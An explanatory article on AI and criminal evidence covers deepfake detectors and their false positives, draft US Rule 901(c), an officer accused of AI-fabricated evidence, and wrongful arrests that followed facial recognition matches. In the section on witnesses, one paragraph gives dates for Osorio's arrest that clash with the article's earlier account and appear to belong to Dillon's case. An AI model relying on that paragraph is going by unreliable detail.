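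The most important later ruling concerned AI-generated video rather than enhanced camera footage. In *State v. Horcasitas*, an Arizona jury convicted a man of manslaughter for shooting another driver at a traffic light. At sentencing, the victim's family played a video they had made, in which an AI likeness of the dead man expressed forgiveness in words his sister had imagined. The judge praised the video, treated the forgiveness as the victim's own, and sentenced the man to ten and a half years.

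On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence, according to Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*. The defendant had not objected, so he had to show fundamental error, and the court found it. The genuine recordings in the video were acceptable, but the synthetic part was unreliable because it presented the sister's words as the victim's. The court held that the family's disclosure that the video was artificial did not cure the problem. The sentencing judge relied on the likeness despite knowing it was artificial, which is a reason to doubt that an "AI-generated" label on a suspect's portrait would do much to protect a witness from its influence.

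## Software that detects deepfakes

In March 2021 the district attorney of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused Raffaela Spone of making deepfakes, images or recordings that AI has generated or altered to look genuine. Prosecutors said she anonymously sent cheerleading coaches fake photos and videos of her daughter's rivals naked, drinking or smoking, hoping to force them off the team, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Bucks County woman created ‘deepfake’ videos to harass rivals* (2021).

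Two months later, prosecutors conceded that their assessment "may not end up being accurate", as quoted in The Daily Dot's *Case against 'deepfake mom' falls apart after prosecutors backtrack*. By the trial in March 2022, they had dropped the deepfake allegation and accused Spone only of harassing three girls through anonymous texts to their parents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks cheerleading mom goes on trial for allegedly harassing her daughter's rivals* (2022). Gizmodo later reported that the images and videos were real. Spone received three years' probation, appealed, and sued the district attorney and the arresting officers for defamation.

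The prosecutors made a false positive error when they treated a genuine recording as fake. Detection software makes the same mistake, and its false positive rate matters as much as the share of fakes it catches.

### Four ways to check a recording

Most detection software is a classifier like the ones that search seized phones for pictures of guns, but developers train it on genuine and fake material. For video, the program often crops the face from each frame, scores the frames and combines the scores. The classifier learns to recognize traces that generators leave, such as the faint regular pattern that can appear when a generator builds a large picture by repeatedly enlarging a small one.

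Compression can erase the traces that deepfake generators leave. JPEG software divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. If a generator's trace has a strength of 7 and the step size is 20, the result is 0.35, which rounds to 0, so the trace is lost. Video compression works in a similar way, and social networks and messaging apps usually compress a clip again when someone uploads it. Compression also leaves marks that a classifier may mistake for tampering.

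Detection software may also miss fakes made by new generators. A classifier learns from the fakes that existed when its developers trained it, and newer generators may leave different or fainter traces. Developers can retrain the classifier, but only after they have collected enough of the new fakes.

A second method looks for things that a real camera or a living person would produce. Shadows should be consistent with the position of the light. Each camera sensor has tiny differences between its pixels, which leave a fixed pattern of noise in every picture it takes, so an examiner who has the camera can check for that pattern. Skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and software can look for that rhythm in a face. Compression removes much of the noise and the colour change, though shadows usually survive it. Newer generators make fewer mistakes about light, and a face swapped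 onto footage of a real actor can still show the actor's pulse. Early deepfakes seldom blinked, which was a useful clue until developers fixed it.

Examiners also read a file's metadata, which lists the time, place and device of the recording and the program that last saved the file. A clip that supposedly came straight from a phone deserves a closer look if its metadata names an editing program. But many apps strip the metadata when they compress a file, and anyone can rewrite it with free software. The editing may also be innocent, such as trimming a video.

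Unlike detection software, signed provenance records prove where a genuine file came from. Under the C2PA standard, which technology and media companies developed, a camera or program computes a hash of the file and signs it with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails after any change to the file, including ordinary compression, and a screenshot carries no record at all. A missing signature is weak evidence of fakery as long as most genuine recordings lack one, and the maker of a deepfake can use a generator that attaches no record. A valid signature doesn't prove that the content is real, because a signing camera will also sign a picture of a screen showing a fake.

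### Detectors on fakes from real circulation

Developers have often tested classifiers on fakes that researchers made for the purpose, and the results looked excellent. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested them on material already circulating online. Its data came from social media and users of a deepfake detection platform during 2024. The dataset consisted of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites in 52 languages.

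The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A 50% fall would take a detector from an AUC of 0.96 to 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

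Commercial detectors did better, as did models that the researchers trained further on the new material, but neither matched the accuracy of human forensic analysts. The choice of data makes the test more relevant to courts, because people mostly upload clips to a detection platform when they already doubt them, and someone has usually doubted a clip before it reaches a judge's attention.

Generators and detectors have both changed since 2024, so the scores are out of date. Detectors will probably continue to perform worse on real-world clips than in laboratory tests, because they are always trained on older fakes. The committee that advises on the US federal rules also noted, in its 2026 draft of a new evidence rule, that deepfakes had become harder for jurors to detect. A lawyer offering a detector's result should therefore have to show how the current version performs on recent clips compressed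 in the same way as the disputed one.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose parties challenge 10,000 clips as possible deepfakes and 2% of them are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine clips.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Genuine | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,160 flagged clips, 180 are fake, or about 16%. The detector's recall is 90%, but its precision is poor. There are 49 genuine clips for every fake, so the 10% of genuine clips it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of fakes it catches. A lawyer who tells a jury that the detector is "90% accurate" and has flagged a clip invites them to think the clip is 90% likely to be fake.

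The calculation is easier with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of fakes flagged / share of genuine clips flagged)

Here the odds that a clip is fake start at 2 to 98, and the flag multiplies them by 0.90/0.10, or 9. The new odds are 18 to 98, a probability of 18/116, or 16%. This result depends heavily on the starting odds. If other evidence had already made it 10% likely that the clip was fake, the same flag would raise the probability to 50%, and a starting probability of 50% would rise to 90%.

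The 2% is an assumption, and the detector's error rates may be optimistic. If it caught only 60% of fakes and wrongly flagged 30% of genuine clips, a flag would raise the probability that a clip is fake from 2% to just under 4%. With the same 2% starting probability, a detector that catches 90% of fakes would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1.8% of genuine clips for a flagged clip to be more likely fake than not.

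If a second detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, flags from both would make the clip about 62% likely to be fake. But two classifiers trained on similar data may make the same mistakes on heavily compressed clips, in which case the second flag adds little.

Using several detectors also lets a party choose which results to present. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 10% of genuine clips, independently of one another, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would flag a genuine clip. The party could then show the court only the results that flagged it. Courts should ask for every result, including those that did not flag the clip.

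Only 20 of the 8,840 unflagged clips are fake, so an unflagged clip has about a 0.2% chance of being fake, down from 2% before screening. On these numbers, the software is better at reassuring people that a clip is genuine than at identifying fakes.

### Fabrication by an insider

Detection software examines the file, but courts also rely heavily on the person who presents it in court. Under Rule 901, a witness with knowledge of a recording can usually authenticate it by testifying that it is what it is claimed to be. The witness is often a police officer, and this testimony can't be trusted if the officer faked the recording.

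In one case of this type, a Derbyshire officer is accused of creating evidence with AI, and police are investigating the allegation as perverting the course of justice. According to Police Professional, the force removed the officer from frontline duties, but as of June 2026 it had not named them, made any arrests, or disclosed their role or the details of the suspected misconduct. *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026) cites a BBC report that this was thought to be the first case of its kind in Britain.

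The officer has since been suspended, according to an October report by the Financial Times. The allegation was still under investigation on 22 October, when Cedar News published *Derbyshire Police Officer Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England* (2026). The Crown Prosecution Service has been contacting defence teams and courts in cases that may be affected. Perverting the course of justice carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Beschizza expects that appeal courts would probably overturn convictions that rested on fabricated material.

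Software that examines faces and voices would be no help if the material turned out to be written, such as a witness statement. Even with a fake video, an insider can get around two of the four methods. The metadata may correctly show that the file came from a police device, and a signature or hash added when the file enters the evidence system will match the fake, because it reveals only changes made later.

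Records that the officer does not control are better protection. A body camera that uploads straight to a server leaves a log, and a second camera or a witness may contradict the fake. Forces can also examine how officers use AI. According to TechSpot, the police watchdog began a separate investigation of a senior Derbyshire detective in August 2026, after the force internally reviewed the detective's use of Copilot and referred the matter. The force had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting and summarising, on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. The detective allegedly entered such data and used Copilot to assess risks and justify decisions in criminal investigations. The watchdog has made no finding.

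### Draft Rule 901(c)

American federal courts have no special rule for deepfakes, so the low standard of Rule 901 applies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), which its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, set out in May 2026 in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

Under the draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication before the judge will look into the claim. If the challenger does so, the party offering the item must show the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

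This second standard is deliberately higher than the ordinary one. Testimony from a witness who knows the recording would normally satisfy Rule 901, but according to the draft's explanatory note, it usually would not be enough here because the witness may sincerely believe that a deepfake is genuine. The rule would also cover items that courts normally accept without a witness, such as newspapers.

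A challenger must also give the other side reasonable notice before trial so that it has time to respond. The draft sets no fixed deadline, and a judge could excuse a lack of notice if, for example, the challenger discovered the problem only after the trial began.

The base-rate calculation matters most at the first step. Evidence is sufficient to support a finding if a reasonable jury could conclude that the fact is more likely than not. If the only evidence is one detector flag, and the chance of fakery beforehand was 2%, the clip is still 84% likely to be genuine, so the judge should not open an inquiry. The flag could be enough if the challenger also had a witness who placed the person in the video somewhere else. A judge who did not do the arithmetic might treat the flag alone as sufficient.

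The first step seems sensible for most evidence. Without it, a party could force the other side into the expense of proving every doorbell video genuine. It is harder on a defendant who suspects the police, because the police would hold the original file and the logs, and the defendant might need both, along with an expert, to shift the burden. The rule would work better if judges ordered the prosecution to hand over those records when a defendant gave a specific reason for doubt.

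The committee decided in May not to propose the rule yet. Few courts have had to deal with deepfakes. Only fifteen judges reported having done so when the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges. Because the technology changes faster than the rules can, the committee wanted a finished draft ready to bring forward quickly. It planned to consult technical experts and lawyers at its autumn 2026 meeting on whether courts need the rule at all, and whether it should cover all AI or only generative AI.

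The survey is good evidence that disputes about deepfakes are rare in federal courts, but weaker evidence that deepfakes themselves are rare, because judges can't report a fake that nobody noticed. It also left out state judges, who handle most American criminal cases.

### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also help people who want to deny genuine evidence. A defendant caught on camera can say that the video is fake, and this sounds more plausible as deepfakes become better known. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Detection software can increase it by flagging genuine videos as fake. In the invented example, the detector flagged 980 genuine clips, and anybody shown in one of them could cite the result to dispute it.

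Draft Rule 901(c) deals with challenges to particular items and leaves to existing law the broader argument that no recording can be trusted. Furman's report cites two cases. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a civil case in New York, a federal judge overturned a judgment for the defendant after its lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

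Judges can stop lawyers from making such arguments, but they can't stop jurors from thinking of them during deliberations. They also don't control what police and prosecutors tell the public before a trial. Spone claims that the Bucks County district attorney and detectives knew that a video of one girl vaping was authentic but kept calling it a deepfake, and Gizmodo reported that sworn statements from a cheerleader and a parent appeared to support her. Whether or not the officials knew, people who heard their announcement in 2021 had little reason to believe the video, which was real.

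## Facial recognition and the arrest in Osorio v. Kilmer

Most flags from a deepfake detector are wrong when fakes are rare, and facial recognition has a similar problem. The software compares one picture with millions of people, nearly all of them innocent, so even a tiny error rate can produce several wrong names. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that a man jailed after a wrong match could sue the detective responsible.

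### The fake cheque in Florence

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at Heritage Bank in Florence, Kentucky, using an apparently fake Texas driving licence. The teller refused and the man left. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's security camera through facial recognition software. The software returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a man with a different name, according to Uniting Now's *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (2026).

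At least one of those results had to be wrong, unless one man was using both names. Kilmer settled on Osorio for reasons not given in Osorio's lawsuit. Osorio alleges that he and the man at the bank had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, and that Kilmer did nothing more to confirm the match.

Florence police policy allows officers to use a face match only as a lead. But when Kilmer applied for an arrest warrant, he wrote that he had identified the suspect with "investigatory tools" and did not mention facial recognition.

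Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where a grand jury indicted him for felony forgery. He spent more than two weeks in jail before posting bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 7 May, after he proved he had been at work in Nebraska when the man walked into the bank. A call to his employer before the arrest would probably have shown the same thing. In January 2026 he sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

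### The ruling on immunity

Kilmer asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. American officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they broke a constitutional rule that was already clear at the time.

Judge S. Chad Meredith let the suit proceed. He held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), and he considered the alleged mistake obvious enough to deny immunity.

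The warrant did not protect Kilmer either. Officers can usually rely on a warrant that a judge has signed, but not if they misled the judge by leaving out facts that would have changed the decision. Meredith saw "good reason" to think Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had "painted a full picture of how he arrived at the conclusion". A full account would presumably have included the second man and the department's policy.

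At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Meredith has not found that Kilmer skipped the checks. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may raise immunity again when the evidence is in. Other judges do not have to follow the decision. Meredith also did not have to decide the harder question of how much corroboration is enough, only whether an officer needs any.

Meredith compared trusting an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. The comparison understates the software's accuracy, which is far better than chance. Its errors are also less random, because the innocent people it picks look like the culprit.

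### How a face search works

The software finds the face in a picture, then rotates and resizes it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A neural network converts the result into a list of numbers, often 512, called a template. Developers train the network on millions of labelled photographs until pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The numbers do not stand for features such as nose width, so nobody can point to the measurement that caused a match.

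Police call the suspect's picture the probe and the stored photographs the gallery. The software compares the probe's template with every template in the gallery and sorts the gallery from most to least similar. It often uses the same similarity formula that case-file assistants apply to text.

Facial recognition software can be set to show an officer only faces that score at or above a threshold. A lower threshold finds more culprits but also flags more innocent people. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) compares this with medical screening, where doctors may accept more false alarms to avoid missing an infectious patient, because they then examine the people flagged. Many police systems apply no real threshold to investigative searches and show a fixed number of top candidates, however weak the scores.

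Match scores are also easy to misread. A 93% match is a point on a scale the software's developer chose, not a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. That chance depends on the quality of the picture, how many faces the software searched, and whether the culprit's photograph was among them.

### Why bigger galleries return more wrong faces

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. The expected number of wrong faces is then simple to calculate:

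wrong faces = photographs in the gallery × false match rate

At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of ten million photographs returns about ten wrong faces on average. It does so even if the culprit isn't in the gallery, and then every face on the list is wrong. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that such a search returns no faces is about one in 22,000.

| Photographs searched | Wrong faces at one in a million | Wrong faces at one in a billion |
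|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (a small watchlist) | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.01 |
| 67 million (the FBI's arrest photos) | 67 | 0.07 |
| 50 billion (a collection taken from the web) | 50,000 | 50 |

The last row is about the size of the database that Clearview AI, which collects photographs from websites and social media, has advertised. Many of its photographs show the same people, so the number of different people wrongly matched would be smaller.

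Suppose there is a 50% chance that the culprit is among the ten million, and that the software finds him 90% of the time if he is. An average search then returns 0.45 correct faces and ten wrong ones, so a face picked at random from the list has about a 4% chance of being the culprit's. The top-ranked face is more likely to be his, but a detective learns less than he might think by comparing it with the still. The software chose that face from ten million because it resembled the suspect's, so the detective should expect a strong resemblance even if the man is innocent.

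### Laboratory scores and camera stills

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of these programs. In its recent tests, the leading algorithms missed roughly one or two people in 1,000 when searching about 12 million good mugshots. NIST uses a strict threshold for this measurement, so that only three in 1,000 searches for somebody who isn't in the database return any face. That is about one false match in four billion comparisons (0.003 divided by 12 million). Ten wrong faces per search therefore result from how police set the software, and a good algorithm with good photographs can avoid them.

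Police often don't have good photographs. A blurred or shadowed face lacks the details that distinguish people, so a genuine match scores lower and may fall below a strict threshold. The officer can then accept finding nobody, or lower the threshold and get more lookalikes. In NIST results from around 2020, one leading algorithm failed on 0.1% of searches with mugshots and 9.3% with photographs taken "in the wild", where people may be turned away or partly hidden. Algorithms have improved since, but a still from a ceiling camera can be much worse than those photographs.

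Aman Bhatta and colleagues (2024) found that blur or low resolution in the probe image can greatly increase false identifications, even when the gallery photographs are of passport quality. NACDL, the American defence lawyers' association, cites their paper in its *Ohio v. Tolbert brief* (2026), filed in a Cleveland murder case. Sharpening the picture with AI does not reliably solve the problem, since Norman and Farid found that recognition got worse when they restored every face.

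Error rates also differ between racial groups. In 2019 NIST reported that many algorithms that compare one photo with another were 10 to 100 times more likely to wrongly match two different people if they were Black or East Asian than if they were white. Some algorithms that search a gallery of photos showed no detectable difference, so the gap is not inevitable.

In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police forces use to search custody photographs on the Police National Database. At one setting, searches for people who weren't in the database returned a wrong face for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

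Police chiefs had already raised the threshold to reduce the bias, but they reversed the change after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost leads would have been correct, and a fair assessment of the trade-off would need to include how many. But the lower threshold mostly harms people from the groups with high error rates.

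### Known wrongful arrests

The best count of Americans wrongly arrested after a face match is the American Civil Liberties Union's, which stood at 15 in June 2026, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). The ten states it listed did not include Kentucky, so Osorio's arrest apparently brings the total to at least 16. The real number is probably higher, since an arrested person may never learn that police used the software.

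Robert Dillon, one of the 15, lives in Fort Myers, Florida. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Police sent a still from the restaurant's camera to the Jacksonville sheriff's office, which ran it through a system kept by the sheriff of Pinellas County. The system returned Dillon as a 93% match. According to Dillon's lawyer, Nathan Wessler, the still came from low-resolution footage taken at an angle, with the man's face in shadow.

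A restaurant employee picked Dillon's photo from a lineup, and police used the match and the employee's statement to get a warrant. But the ACLU says an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer. A search of number-plate reader records found no sign of Dillon's car in the area. When an officer phoned him, he denied involvement and described the scar that runs from his hairline to his nose.

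Deputies arrested Osorio in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges two months later. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), his lawyers argue that police let the facial recognition software "stand in for an investigation".

Gadget Review reports that police also ignored or left out favourable evidence in the case of another Florida man, named Richardson, whose work timecards supported his alibi (*Are AI Arrests Becoming An Epidemic?*, Gadget Review). Police had photographed surveillance screens with a phone and searched with those pictures, which further lowers the image quality. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2026. By then he had lost his job, car and home after nearly three months in jail, according to Gizmodo's *AI Facial Recognition Software Leads to False Arrests, Ruined Lives in Florida*.

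A third Florida case shows that dropping the charges may not undo the damage. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes how Jacksonville officers wrongly arrested a 38-year-old father, whom the article calls Nick. The arrest cost him $45,000, a court separated him from his daughter for a time, and the police report remained after a judge ordered it expunged.

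The same omissions occur elsewhere:

| Person | Accusation | What police missed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Cheque fraud, Kentucky | Allegedly made no further checks; he was at work in Nebraska |
| Robert Dillon | Luring a child, Florida | Facial scar, distance, no sightings of his car |
| Richardson | Florida case | Work timecards |
| Randal Reid | Theft and bank fraud, Louisiana | Visible physical differences from the man on video |
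| Angela Lipps | Bank fraud, North Dakota | Bank records placing her in Tennessee |

US Marshals arrested Lipps, then 50, at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She spent about six months in jail and is suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

Reid's case is the closest to Osorio's. Louisiana deputies got warrants against Reid and two other men for the same theft, then cancelled all of them. According to the AI Incident Database, the deputies told the judge who signed all the warrants only that they had "a credible source". Resch gives other examples of wording that gives a judge no reason to ask about an algorithm, such as a report that officers identified a car "upon review of surveillance footage".

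These cases suggest that police could usually have found the mistake. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that The Washington Post examined eight wrongful arrests and found that officers had not checked alibis in six, had failed to collect key evidence in five, had ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and had ignored contradictory evidence in two. Seven of the eight people were Black. Laboratory studies suggest that software's suggestions can sway even people who compare the faces carefully.

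### When a witness confirms the match

Unlike in Osorio's case, a witness picked Dillon out, so police could say they had corroborated the match, and courts may accept that. In Detroit, officers ran petrol station video through facial recognition, put an old photo of Porcha Woodruff in a lineup, and arrested her after a carjacking victim chose it. She was eight months pregnant and spent ten hours in jail, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025, finding that the officer was not immediately aware of any evidence that would have ruled her out, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

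The witness and the software are likely to make the same mistake. After a face search, an innocent suspect is in the lineup because he resembles the culprit more than nearly anybody else in the gallery, and the other people in the lineup probably resemble the culprit less. In an ordinary lineup, an innocent suspect is there for another reason, such as a tip about his car.

Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 6% of the time, and a lookalike chosen by software 40% of the time. If the suspect had a 5% chance of being guilty before the lineup, being picked would raise it to about 34% in the ordinary case, because the odds multiply by 60/6, or 10. After a face search, the odds multiply by only 60/40, and the chance of guilt rises to about 7%. These percentages are invented, but the lineup will be weaker evidence whenever the software has chosen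 a lookalike. Evidence unrelated to the suspect's face, such as where his phone was, doesn't have this weakness.

A rule against arrests on an uncorroborated match would therefore have protected Osorio but perhaps not Woodruff. Dillon's case may test that gap, because police had a witness but also had evidence pointing away from Dillon. In the judge's view, the detective in Woodruff's case had no such contrary evidence.

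### The case for using it

Police argue that face searches solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved, and there is evidence for this. In 2018, a gunman who killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland refused to identify himself, and police used a face search to identify him when his fingerprint results were slow to come back. The New York Police Department reported that its detectives requested 7,024 searches that year, got possible matches in 1,851 cases and made 998 arrests. Not every arrest leads to a conviction, and detectives might have solved some of those cases anyway, but the software very likely helped.

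London's police have better evidence that a strict threshold works. They scan passing faces against a watchlist of wanted people. In the year to September 2025, they reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. This task is very different from searching custody photographs with a blurred still, because the watchlist is small, police control the camera, and an officer can speak to the person before deciding what to do.

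Police forces also say that they treat a match only as a lead. The Jacksonville sheriff's office called the software "one tool among many". The Pinellas sheriff's office, which runs the system that flagged Dillon, told WUSF, "Facial recognition results are never matches," and said that an officer who relies on them alone is responsible for the mistake. That is a fair statement of the law, and Dillon's amended complaint does not name the sheriff as a defendant. But the Florence department had the same policy, and Kilmer still got a warrant because nobody else had to check whether he had followed it. A stronger safeguard would be to require a supervisor to see the still, the matched photograph and one piece of independent evidence before the application goes to a judge.

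*Plausible Cause* (2017), a law review article, argues that probable cause requires an explanation that a judge can examine, and that a tool's success rate isn't one. Its example is police asking for a warrant to search a flat solely because of such a rate. A face match can meet the requirement for an explanation more easily than most software results because the judge can look at both photographs, but only if the officer supplies them.

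### State v. Arteaga and the defence's right to know

The leading American decision on what the defence may learn about a facial recognition search came from New Jersey. In November 2019, somebody robbed a mobile phone shop in West New York, a town across the river from Manhattan. A state intelligence centre ran a facial recognition search on a still from the surveillance footage and found no match. A detective then sent the footage to the New York police, whose analyst returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses picked him from sets of photographs, and prosecutors charged him.

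Arteaga's lawyers asked for the details of the search, and the trial judge refused. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court reversed that decision, holding that due process entitled him to the information because it bore directly on whether the identification was reliable. The request covered:

- the software's name, version, source code and error rates, and its results in NIST's tests
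- the original still and every edited copy
- the full list of candidates, with their ranks or scores
- the size and contents of the database
- the analyst's report, training and qualifications

The candidate list may be the most useful item, because anyone else on it is a possible alternative suspect. In Osorio's case, it would have shown the man on Facebook. The edited copies matter because an analyst may crop, brighten or mirror a still until the software returns somebody plausible. The source code would probably help least, because a neural network's behaviour comes mostly from the numbers it learned in training. An expert would learn more by running the same version of the software on pictures of known people taken with the same camera.

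The court did not exclude the match or decide that the software was unreliable. Arteaga later pleaded guilty, so no jury heard a challenge to the search. The decision also helps only defendants who know that police ran a facial recognition search, which they would not have learned from an affidavit like Kilmer's.

Judges can respond to that omission by excluding evidence found under the warrant. In Ohio, a Cuyahoga County judge excluded what police said was a murder weapon after defence lawyers argued that the search warrant affidavit was misleading and relied on inadmissible evidence, according to a news report reposted by Centennial Man (2025). Cleveland police had identified the suspect with Clearview AI. Prosecutors appealed, and lawyers were still filing appeal briefs in the case, *Ohio v. Tolbert*, in April 2026.

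Some legislatures have written the corroboration rule into law. Washington State and Maryland both bar police from basing probable cause solely on a face match, and both require prosecutors to tell defendants about the search. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. In the European Union, the AI Act forbids police from making a decision that harms someone based solely on the output of a system that searches recorded footage for faces. England and Wales have no statute specific to facial recognition, though the government began consulting on one in December 2025.

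Detroit has gone further on lineups. In 2024 it paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom officers had wrongly arrested for shoplifting, and agreed to change its policy. Its officers may no longer arrest someone or put them in a photo lineup based solely on a face match. They must first find independent evidence linking the person to the crime.

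## Experiments on whether investigators defer to machines

In several wrongful arrests that followed face searches, officers had evidence against the match or could easily have found some. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, links this conduct to "cognitive surrender", in which people let a machine's answer replace their own thinking. Real cases can't settle whether the software caused the mistake, because nobody knows what the same officers would have done without it. Experiments can provide better evidence by keeping the case evidence the same and randomly varying the machine's output.

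### Fingerprint examiners and the ranked list

A fingerprint database search works much like a face search. The computer compares a mark from a crime scene with stored prints and lists the most similar ones. An examiner then compares each candidate with the mark and declares an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result.

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order of the list matters. The work also appeared in a forensic journal in 2012. Dror and Wertheim included prepared lists in the normal casework of 23 examiners without telling them about the study. This is a major strength because people may take more care when they know a researcher is watching.

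The researchers used 160 marks of medium or low quality. A search of just over 3,000 sets of prints produced a list of 10 or 20 candidates for each mark. They made five versions of each list, one without the true match and four with it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. Each examiner received one version per mark and had to judge every candidate, making 2,400 comparisons per person and 55,200 altogether.

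| Position of the true match | True matches missed |
|---|---|
| Top | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 26.3% |

A miss means that the examiner excluded the right person or called the comparison inconclusive. The differences in miss rates between positions could easily be chance (p = 0.34). But examiners spent longer on a true match when it was at the top than when the same print was lower down, and quick comparisons went wrong more often. Position mattered most when examiners were quick, because they were then more likely to miss a match that wasn't at the top, and it made little difference when they took their time.

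Examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of prints in the first two positions. In 37 of these, the examiner reported more than one match on the same list. A list can't contain more than one match, so they may just have clicked the wrong button. The other 12 were also concentrated at the top, and some were on lists that had the true match further down.

Dror and Wertheim take this as proof that a print's position in the list misled the examiners. The weaker conclusion that it may have is safer, because the computer had ranked the wrong prints by similarity, so the best lookalike was usually near the top.

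In a further experiment they shuffled the candidates on some lists. False identifications still clustered near the top, which supports their interpretation, but there were only 31 such errors, too few to analyse the shuffled lists separately.

The false identification rate may be higher in real casework, because a national database of tens of millions of prints contains closer lookalikes, as a large face gallery does.

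### How a verdict shifts a face comparison

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin studied how a verdict on a pair of faces affects the next person who looks at them. They recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who misjudged easy celebrity pairs. The rest judged 12 difficult pairs on paper, using a seven-point scale from certain that the faces showed different people to certain that they showed the same person.

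One group saw only the faces. The researchers told the other groups that either a computer or a person had already reviewed each pair, and printed "same person" or "different people" beside it. Half of the volunteers in these groups saw each pair with one label and half with the other, so the labels carried no information.

| Label | Same-person pairs judged the same | Different-person pairs judged the same | Sensitivity | Criterion |
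|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

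Here the hit rate is the share of same-person pairs judged to be the same person, and the false alarm rate is the share of different-person pairs judged to be the same person. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. For the "same person" label, z(72%) is about 0.58 and z(25%) is about −0.67, which gives a criterion of about 0.05. For the "different people" label, the values are 0.41 and −0.95, which gives a criterion of 0.27. A lower criterion means people need less resemblance to call two faces a match.

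The labels had no clear effect on sensitivity, which is how well the volunteers could tell faces apart, but they shifted the criterion, which is how much resemblance the volunteers required before accepting a match. Volunteers accepted a weaker resemblance when somebody had already declared a match. Telling a detective to look more carefully may therefore not help much, because the detective may already be looking carefully but applying a lower standard.

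More volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%), but labels from the two sources swayed them equally. A colleague's opinion can therefore bias a reviewer as much as a computer's output can.

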